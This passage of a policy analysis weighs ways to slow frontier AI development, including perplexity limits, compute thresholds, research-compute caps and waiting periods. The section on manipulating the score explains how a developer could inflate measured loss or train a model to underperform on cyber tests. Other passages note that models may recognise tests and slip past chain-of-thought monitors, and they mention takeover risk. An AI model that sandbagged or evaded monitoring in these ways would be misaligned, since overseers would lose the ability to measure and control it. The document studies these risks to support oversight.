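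For most dangerous capabilities the rule is reasonable, because the company can usually correct a false alarm by dropping the safeguards after better tests. Until then, the model may refuse legitimate requests from people who defend networks, which is a real but temporary problem. The rule becomes less useful as models improve, though. If tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability in any new model, every new model gets the same safeguards and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

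It also can't be applied to a ban on training. Before a run begins, nobody can confidently rule out dangerous capabilities in a larger model. A government that banned every run it couldn't clear in advance would therefore ban all runs larger than those already completed.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, posted on 22 November 2026, proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity, a measure that lies between compute and capability, and on other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

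Perplexity comes from the loss, the average error in predicting text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator does the same for every token in the test text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages them and reverses the sign:

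loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 1.03 and the perplexity is 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports *log-perplexity*, which is the loss itself.

Pachocki thinks that pre-training creates a model's abilities and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw them out. If that is right, progress in pre-training should stay informative even as individual benchmarks become too easy. As evidence, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The test set is a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

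| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | A model given open mathematical problems | Groundbreaking results |
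| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Expected next | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because it doesn't need a separate correction for better pre-training methods, which lower the loss even if the compute stays the same. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, posting in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Developers also track the loss during a run and can predict it fairly well from smaller runs, so they could stop before crossing the limit. They can measure it to about a hundredth, whereas the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was uncertain by a factor of more than 20.

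Developers can't tell from a precise loss figure which abilities a model will have. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand that these capabilities would appear at these losses. thezvi questions whether the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. The published losses therefore can't show that 0.70 is dangerous and 0.76 is safe, but they do give developers a reason to pause near the lowest loss already tested. This applies the past-conditions method to a new control variable.

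### Four weaknesses Pachocki names

Pachocki lists four problems with perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses advances outside pre-training, most notably step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some text is unpredictable however good the model is.

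The choice of test data affects which abilities a score reflects, as well as comparisons between companies. OpenAI used its own code because it relies on that most to judge its progress, and Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. A model could become much better at biology with little change in its score on OpenAI's code, so a regulator worried about pathogens would want test text from biology.

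Loss is hard to compare across developers partly because it is averaged per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would put its models closer to any fixed limit.

Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte text equally well, with a total loss of 800. If the first model's *tokenizer*, the program that divides the text, produces 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.80 per token. If the second's produces 1,300, the loss is 0.62, already past the window where Pachocki expects new abilities. Dividing by the length of the text instead removes the difference:

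bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × bytes)

Both models then score 0.29. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this unit for future comparisons in a reply that thezvi reproduces. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models, because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test set. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Suleyman said was in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

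OpenAI's own series may have the same problem. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worry that the graph doesn't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

Larger test sets and a common unit would probably solve most of the comparison problem. The unknown floor is harder to solve, because the error grows as models improve.

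### How the unknown floor distorts a limit

The floor is the term E in the scaling law used earlier to estimate algorithmic progress. As an illustration, suppose that the part of the loss above the floor falls as effective compute rises:

L − E = a × C^(−0.15)

L is the measured loss, C is effective compute and a is a constant. Turning the law around shows how much compute a given loss implies:

C = (a / (L − E))^(1/0.15)

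The exponent 1/0.15 is about 6.7, so a small change in the distance above the floor implies a large change in compute. If the true distance is 0.2, measuring it as 0.18 multiplies the implied compute by (0.20/0.18)^6.7, or about 2. If the true distance is 0.1, the same error of 0.02 multiplies it by (0.10/0.08)^6.7, or about 4.4.

The table applies the same law to a model with a loss of 0.76 and shows how much more effective compute would reduce the loss to 0.70. The three floors are made up because nobody knows the real one.

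| Floor (E) | Loss remaining above the floor at 0.76 | Effect of a 0.02 error on implied compute | Effective compute needed to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.6 times | 4.4 times as much |
| 0.56 | 0.20 | 2 times | 11 times as much |
| 0.66 | 0.10 | 4.4 times | 450 times as much |

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example of test intervals, developers would take a little under a year to go from 0.76 to 0.70 with the middle floor, and about two and a half years with the highest. Two regulators who agree on a limit of 0.70 could therefore disagree widely about how much progress it permits.

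The floor matters less for a first limit set near today's models, because a company can compare its loss with 0.76 without knowing E, just as it can compare a FLOP count with 10^25. It matters for the *successive* limits that OpenAI has in mind. If negotiators lowered the permitted loss by 0.02 at a time, each step would allow a larger jump in effective compute than the last. Pachocki expects the same effect in capability, with smaller gains in perplexity bringing larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Negotiators could shrink the steps as the loss falls, but they would need an estimate of the floor to know by how much.

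### Manipulating the score

Developers normally want a low loss, but a developer close to a perplexity limit would want its loss to look higher than it is. It could fairly easily raise the measured loss without making the model less useful.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published an assessment on 2 December. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the perplexity infinite.

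A developer wouldn't need to go that far. If 1 percent of the tokens in the test text were of one kind, and the model gave each of them a probability of one in a billion, the loss would rise by about 0.2, almost the whole difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open mathematical problems. Auditors would easily notice such a large error on a single type of token. They might find it harder to notice if the developer mixed 5 percent of random guessing into all the model's predictions, which would raise the loss by at most about 0.05 without changing which token the model gave the highest probability.

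Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch the cruder tricks by reading the training algorithms and data, and could give the model a short round of extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. But auditors would struggle to say whether some changes counted as cheating, because a company might have innocent reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, change its tokenizer, or add data that happens to raise the loss on the test text.

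Davidmanheim thinks the loss of a newly pre-trained model is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, though easy to sabotage on a known test set. That comparison seems right, because a developer that wants its model to fail a test of cyber skills can train it to refuse or answer badly, and evaluators may not notice. To check either measure, an auditor needs access to the model and the training code, which no common standard yet provides.

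### Progress that a perplexity limit would leave alone

A perplexity limit holds the result of pre-training roughly constant, whatever combination of compute and algorithms produced it. Developers could still improve their models through post-training, better tools and longer reasoning. How much the limit would slow progress depends on how much of it comes from those sources.

OpenAI's history suggests that a limit on pre-training loss can miss nearly all progress in capability. thezvi reads the graph as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI developed its reasoning models. If the industry had adopted a limit at GPT-4's loss in 2023, it would have stopped the larger GPT-4.5 but might have allowed most of the other progress up to late 2025. Pre-training improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onward. Pachocki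 attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same thing across reasoning models with public parameters, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Ivanov estimated that the score rose 52 percent as fast among models with the same base-model perplexity as it did among the best open models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was about the same whether Ivanov calculated perplexity on code, web pages or other training text.

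If the estimate carried over to the leading closed models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Gains that would have taken one year would take about 1.9 years (confidence interval 1.3 to 2.9). Ivanov says it is far from certain that the estimate carries over. Under a limit, companies would put more money and staff into post-training, which could bring gains from it faster than in the past. Those gains could also slow down if further ones require better pre-trained models.

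Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into an AI that does AI research better than any human, and that this AI could probably build still more capable systems despite the limit. They conclude that a lasting slowdown would require limits on more than perplexity. Their scenario is speculative, but the history from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 makes it hard to dispute the weaker claim that a company can make great progress with its pre-training loss almost unchanged.

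Using both measures would help. If a developer had to stop on reaching either a loss of 0.76 or a fixed score on capability tests, gains from post-training would count against the second limit. The developer would again face scoring errors like those in METR's three readings, but only for the part of progress that the loss doesn't capture. Pachocki's wording, which refers to perplexity "and other measurements", allows such a combination.

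### Unused progress and the case for a first limit

Companies could also continue pre-training research while the limit was in force. They would accumulate better methods and more chips without using them in a new frontier model, a reserve that critics call an *overhang*. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could rise very quickly. Someone might also steal the methods and use them outside the agreement.

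The illustrative scaling law gives a rough size for the jump. Suppose that for a year companies hold at a loss of 0.76, which is 0.2 above the floor, while chips and methods together improve twelvefold. The first run after the limit ends could lower the loss to about 0.70, where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities. Restrictions on algorithmic research would reduce the jump but not eliminate it. If chips improved fourfold and methods not at all, the loss would still fall to about 0.72.

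Larsen and colleagues accept this objection and still support the proposal. A temporary limit delays dangerous capabilities, and an overhang makes the limit harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Companies might also keep the limit or relax it gradually, which would prevent the jump. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst manipulation and think companies could amend an imperfect standard over time.

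Of the four weaknesses Pachocki lists, they worry mainly about progress outside pre-training. They think a third party could easily put together a shared test set. Perplexity's loose connection to real tasks and its unknown floor make it hard to decide *when* to impose a limit, but they set these two weaknesses aside because they believe AI development should slow down now, while safety research, security and society aren't ready. Someone who doesn't share that belief has less reason to do so, since perplexity alone can't show that the present level is the right place to stop.

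They support the plan only if a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They would favour it much more if it also limited progress on pre-training algorithms, and they prefer some other ways of slowing development, such as capping the compute companies use for research or requiring delays before deployment.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal, and Microsoft promised to share its own pre-training progress on a common test set. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, called perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit. Davidmanheim thinks limits on pre-training alone are fundamentally insufficient and would start by halting all training until developers agreed on rules.

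The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. The condition for lifting a limit is also unspecified. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitors*, which read the reasoning a model writes out and look for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, and expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them.

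If the limit is tied to monitoring, nobody has to identify the loss at which danger begins. Developers would have to show that they can supervise their current models before they build stronger ones. But someone would have to define successful supervision, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A monitor that catches 99 percent of planted misbehaviour in tests might still miss misbehaviour by a model that recognises the tests, so this kind of limit would replace uncertainty about capability with uncertainty about the monitor.

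Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that researchers will soon be able to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If that is right, companies that adopted the limit would eventually have to choose between keeping it indefinitely and accepting weaker evidence than they had promised to require.

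## Testing whether a limit is usable

A correctly calculated limit can still be unusable. It may be too low for inspectors to enforce, or a small change in one estimate may reverse the decision the limit was supposed to settle. *Sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much a result changes when its inputs change, can reveal both problems before the limit becomes law.

### The running example two years from now

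The running example puts the onset level at about 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, give or take 1.5 orders of magnitude, which makes the 5 percent limit about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a government wants a limit that will carry the same risk in two years. It needs three more estimates:

- Better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, with a 90 percent range from 1 (no progress) to 50.
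- New post-training techniques are worth a tenfold increase in training compute over the two years, with a range of 5 to 20.
- Inspectors can measure the compute of a training run to within a factor of two.

The central estimate of the onset level in two years is 10^27 divided by 6 × 6 × 10, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. To find the spread, the government converts each range to base-10 logarithms. The standard deviations are 1.5 for the onset level with today's methods, 1.03 for two years of algorithmic progress and 0.18 each for post-training and measurement. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

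√(1.5² + 1.03² + 0.18² + 0.18²) = 1.84

log₁₀ L = 24.44 − 1.645 × 1.84 = 21.42

The limit L is therefore about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of today's. If the government could hold algorithms and post-training fixed for the two years, L would be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Finding the input that matters

The simplest method is to vary one input at a time from the low end of its range to the high end, keep the others at their central values and record how much the result changes. In the running example, varying only the yearly algorithmic gain can put the onset level anywhere from 4 × 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

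This is easy to do and explain, but it treats the ends of every range as equally important and doesn't show how the errors combine. *Shares of variance* show how they combine. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the analyst can calculate what percentage of the total comes from each input. Squaring makes large uncertainties dominate. For example, the standard deviation for post-training is about an eighth of the one for the onset level, but its share of the variance is less than a sixtieth of the onset level's share.

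An input with a small share of the variance can still be important. The post-training gain lowers the limit tenfold, so leaving it out would be a serious mistake. It supplies only 1 percent of the variance because the example assumes its size is fairly well known.

The shares also depend on the errors being independent. A model close to a dangerous capability may also be good at AI research, so a low onset level and fast algorithmic progress may tend to occur together. If their correlation is 0.5, the 5 percent limit falls by another factor of four, to about 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

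A *break-even value* is the value of an input at which the decision changes. Scher and colleagues propose a ban at 10^24 FLOP. If the government left it unchanged for two years, the chance that the onset level lies below it would rise from 2.3 percent to about 40 percent. If the government accepts only a 5 percent chance and can freeze post-training but not algorithms, the ban would stay within the accepted risk only if algorithms improved less than 1.8-fold a year. The main estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold. If post-training improved tenfold, the risk would exceed 5 percent even with no algorithmic progress. The main advantage of break-even values is that an analyst can reach this conclusion without knowing the true rate.

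The *value of better information* is the most a regulator should give up to learn something before deciding. It equals the expected loss from errors if the regulator decides now, minus the expected loss if it learns the answer first. A 5 percent limit is the best choice if setting the limit too high is 19 times as bad as setting it too low. The expected loss is then about 2.06 times the standard deviation, in units of the benefit from one more order of magnitude of compute. The standard deviation is now 1.84, so the expected loss is 3.8 units. Learning the exact rate of algorithmic progress would reduce the standard deviation to 1.52 and the expected loss to 3.1 units, so that information is worth about 0.65 units.

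| Input | Central value (90 percent range) | Onset level in two years if only this input varies (FLOP) | Share of variance | Value of knowing it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset level with today's methods | 10^27 FLOP (3.4 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^29) | 9.5 × 10^21 to 8.1 × 10^26 | 66% | 1.6 |
| Algorithmic progress per year | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 4 × 10^22 to 10^26 | 32% | 0.65 |
| Post-training gains over two years | 10-fold (5 to 20) | 1.4 × 10^24 to 5.6 × 10^24 | 1% | 0.02 |
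| Measured compute | Correct (half to double) | 1.4 × 10^24 to 5.6 × 10^24 | 1% | 0.02 |

Measuring training runs more precisely would hardly improve the limit, though inspectors still need measurements good enough to prove a violation. It would be most valuable to know the onset level, where the dangerous capability first appears, but the surest way to learn it is to build a model that has that capability. Experiments on algorithmic progress are less than half as valuable, but researchers can do them safely. A study has no value for a government's decision to ban training above 10^24 FLOP if the government would keep the ban at that level whatever the study found.

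### Three tests of usability

A limit is usable if it passes three tests. Inspectors must be able to enforce it. The decision it supports must stay the same across the plausible values of the inputs. Someone must be able to measure the input that contributes most to the uncertainty, or a rule must fix its value.

The limit of 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP can't be enforced, because sixteen H100 chips, which Scher and colleagues would let people keep outside monitored facilities, could do that much training in under two days. At the chip prices Clark assumed, the run would cost about $1,800. The limit also depends heavily on the standard deviation assumed for today's onset level, the dominant input, which nobody can measure in advance. It rises to 1.1 × 10^22 if the standard deviation is 1 instead of 1.5, and falls to 5 × 10^20 if it is 2.

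One decision still holds, however. The next table shows the chance that, in two years, the onset level will be below each of three proposed limits, for different standard deviations (SD) of today's onset level.

| Limit (FLOP) | Methods improve as assumed, SD 1 to 2 | Methods fixed, SD 1 | Methods fixed, SD 1.5 | Methods fixed, SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 38–42% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| 10^25 | 60–65% | 2.5% | 9% | 16% |
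| 10^27 | 87–96% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If methods improve as assumed, all three limits carry far more than a 5 percent risk at every spread. A government could therefore conclude that none of them is safe to leave unchanged for two years, even though it can't say what the right figure would be.

The example ignores test results from existing models. If the regulator fully trusts tests showing that models trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP lack the capability, the risk of a 10^24 FLOP limit in two years falls from 40 to about 15 percent. The limit that keeps the risk at 5 percent rises to roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need several months for a run of that size, so enforcement starts to look possible. Better tests of existing models might therefore do more to make a limit usable than better estimates of algorithmic progress.

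The limit of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which assumes fixed methods, is easier to enforce because the same 16 chips would need more than six years to reach it. But inspectors would also have to enforce the freeze on methods, and important experiments can be small. Barnett found that the original transformer took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. To keep a ban at 10^24 FLOP within the accepted risk, restrictions on research wouldn't have to stop algorithmic progress completely. They would have to hold it to the break-even rate of 1.8-fold a year, which is below the slowest of the main estimates, and post-training could not improve at all.

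Whether the spread changes the decision depends on which limit the government is considering. With methods fixed, a limit of 10^27 is too high at every spread. A ban at 10^24 is acceptable unless the spread is near the top of the range. The verdict on 10^25 changes between a standard deviation of 1 and 1.5, so the calculation gives little guidance on that limit. The onset level now accounts for almost 99 percent of the variance, and no rule can fix that level. The regulator can at least learn about it gradually, by testing each slightly larger model before allowing the next.

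### Acting before the number is known

Climate scientists faced a similar problem with the upper end of climate sensitivity. A doubling of CO2 by itself would warm the planet by about 1.2°C, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour amplify this. If f is the strength of the feedbacks, the sensitivity is

S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

An f of 0.6 gives an S of 3°C, 0.7 gives 4°C and 0.8 gives 6°C. Near the top of the range, a small uncertainty in f produces a large one in S, so even good measurements may not rule out very high values of S. Myles Allen and David Frame argued in *Call Off the Quest* (2007) that governments shouldn't wait for a firm upper bound on S before cutting emissions, and could revise their targets as they saw how the climate responded.

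*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* applies much the same reasoning to AI. Nobody can predict when the critical period will come, so nobody can time a pause well. A pause that starts too early stops progress when safety work isn't yet very productive, and it delays the evidence that would show when the critical period begins. The essay argues instead for brakes that a government can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a rate officials can change or a tax with a variable rate.

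Adjusting a limit over time works if evidence arrives before the damage becomes irreversible and the regulator can respond in time. Rules that trigger scrutiny meet both conditions fairly well, because an official who finds that 10^25 FLOP covers too many harmless models can raise the figure next year. MIRI doubts that a ban on superintelligence would meet these conditions, so it wants the ban to start at a low threshold, though its draft also lets governments revise the limit. MIRI and the advocates of adjustable limits disagree mainly about where the limit should start, and about whether a developer should have to show that a larger run is safe or a regulator should have to show that it is dangerous.

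Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes existing rules that use them.

They concede much of the criticism, though, because none of the three links (compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk) is tight. Performance on some tasks has even worsened for a time as models grew. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

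A correlation of that strength is good enough for some purposes. Heim and Koessler propose that rules based on crude measures should impose only light, provisional duties, and that more accurate measures should determine when heavier duties apply. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether contaminants exceed a screening concentration and only then does a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, but it doesn't treat reaching that number as proof that a platform is dangerous.

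Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a regulator who tests for dangerous capabilities still has to decide which models to test. Full evaluations are expensive, and requiring them for every new model could ruin small companies and use up thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no such risk. Alternative criteria, such as the number of users, are known only after release. This seems a convincing defence of using a compute threshold to choose which models to test, though it is weaker for reasoning models, whose abilities depend less on pre-training. For these, the article suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold, though it calls the last option "a bit of a fudge".

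Anthropic combined several measures in a framework it published in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The criteria would be reviewed at least annually and would eventually shift from compute to capability. The financial tests would exempt small companies, including any that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler report that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so this exemption would matter more over time.

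### Capping the share of compute used for research

Some recent proposals limit how fast companies can improve their models, rather than relying on the onset level. They aim to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors. The fear is that once this process no longer depends on human researchers, it could cause an *intelligence explosion*, a very rapid rise in capability.

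*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. This capabilities work includes training better models, experimenting with algorithms, preparing data and running AI assistants that help with any of these. The company would have to use the rest of its computing power for other purposes, such as serving customers or safety research.

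In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses about 66 percent of its compute for capabilities and 4 percent for other research. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They wrote the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any detail of it. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put stronger rules in place.

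A simple calculation gives a delay of similar size. Cutting the capabilities share from 66 to 15 percent reduces capabilities compute 4.4-fold. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, capabilities compute returns to its original level in about 13 months. The delay is sensitive to both the growth rate and the starting share. It would be about 26 months if total compute only doubled each year, and less than nine months at fourfold growth if the company had been using 40 percent for capabilities.

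The same calculation shows that a share cap delays progress only once. After the initial cut, research compute capped at 15 percent of the total still quadruples when the total does, so it grows as fast as before. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* instead proposes a fixed ceiling on total research compute, with a progressive tax below it and a cap on individual training runs as a backstop. The ceiling is for risks that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for harms that grow smoothly and give society time to adapt. A fixed ceiling would keep slowing research as long as it lasted, but someone would have to choose its level.

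The calculation also assumes that a company with less research compute makes correspondingly less progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases its model on a related assumption, that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI models' time horizons. The assumption, which the paper calls contestable, excludes the possibility that AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone, the case that supporters of a compute cap fear most. If that is possible, a cap would delay the intelligence explosion by less than the model implies.

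So the cap relies on an estimate of how much AI progress depends on compute, rather than an estimate of the onset level. That dependence is also uncertain, but it is easier to study because researchers can compare what teams achieve with different amounts of compute, without building a dangerous model. An error would also be less serious, since a cap intended to produce twelve months of delay might still produce six.

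### Verifying the cap

Officials can enforce a cap on research only if they can see how a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job with the person responsible, the type of chip, the hours used and the model or data involved. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into two groups, capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the figures.

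In the supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that this basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies a strong reason to evade it. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent might really be using 21 percent. The delay in the simple calculation above would then fall from 13 months to 10. An error of this size weakens the cap much less than an error in the definition of capabilities work.

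Larsen and Dean count any job that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They acknowledge that this category is hard to define precisely and has many borderline cases. For instance, research on monitoring a model's reasoning might also help engineers train a better model. Larsen and Dean worry that a company could misclassify such work, or use computers outside the company, without anyone deliberately lying.

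In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a way to avoid relying on the definition. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for transparent safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project in the safety category was really about safety, because the company would have to publish the code and results, with few exceptions, and competitors would benefit from any capability gains it hid there. The government would also measure capabilities with a combined index and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow. The rule would therefore still use a capability measurement, but an error in it would only make the adjustment too large or too small.

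### Waiting periods

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Once a company had a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

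Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days and that the delay could grow. Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with a model of AI progress. Starting the 60- to 90-day rule in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A permanent 14-day rule would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research would continue in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly understates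 this delay.

On these estimates, a waiting period delays the automation of AI research by about its own length and the automation of office work by up to twice its length. If the ratio held for longer periods, delaying automated AI research by a year would require a waiting period of about a year. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they generously assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement to a model.

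How much a waiting period slows progress depends on how much the newest models contribute to AI research, which METR investigated at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the investigation's central finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

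These figures give a rough ceiling on the effect. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, removing AI's contribution would cut the speed by 40 percent, to 1.2 times the earlier speed. Across METR's interval, the reduction ranges from 18 to 53 percent. A waiting period removes much less, because researchers can keep using the previous model. The ceiling rises as AI does more of the research, so the rule would slow progress more when its supporters most want it to.

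Sceptics doubt that AI is speeding up research so much. Noahpinion summarises arguments by Ramez Naam, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI has automated only short pieces of the research process and that each further advance takes more money and compute. The METR report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own capability measure, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter. If the sceptics are right, a waiting period would do little good or harm.

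### The thresholds that come back

Amodei's waiting period doesn't use an onset level, but it applies only to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, and someone has to decide what counts as significant. A company could release a series of updates, each too small to start the clock, and end up with a much better model without ever waiting. Lifland and colleagues' version avoids this by using dates: companies could do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. An auditor can check a date more easily than a capability, although the rule would need to define when a model that its developer keeps updating has finished training.

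No formula supports a period of 60 to 90 days. The right length depends partly on how long evaluators need to find a problem in a new model and how long the company needs to fix it. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), considers Amodei's periods "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. An agency with the power to lengthen the period could respond to this criticism if it had evidence of how long testing takes. Companies can collect that evidence during the trial periods they are already running.

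Another of Amodei's principles also depends on something poorly measured. Diario TI reports that he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap compute. His essay gives no values for these thresholds, which an agency would set. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. They think companies might continue as before with official approval.

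*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would encourage a company to move resources away from the riskiest research only once that company had crossed a threshold. A permanent cap on research compute doesn't require estimating these thresholds, but it restricts research even if danger is far away. A cap that takes effect only at a threshold avoids that early restriction, but it depends on detecting the crossing in time.

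Lifland and colleagues see a limit on risk itself as the ideal rule, for example less than 1 percent existential risk per month from each company. A company at that limit would run an 11 percent risk over a year. The rule would let companies proceed quickly whenever they had strong evidence of safety, but it depends entirely on risk estimates, the least reliable quantity a regulator could use. Lifland and colleagues accept that the rule would be less robust than their simpler options if the government was incompetent or acted in bad faith.

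### Whether the time gained would last

Limits on compute can build up an overhang, as perplexity limits can. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, rapid progress follows only if a government suddenly lifts the restriction or someone evades it, and progress can then catch up to where it would have been. A share cap makes a sudden jump easy because the company can keep buying chips while the cap is in force. On the day the cap ended, a company could raise research from 15 back to 66 percent of its compute, more than quadrupling its research compute without installing new machines. A waiting period builds up less overhang because it keeps only the most recent models out of research.

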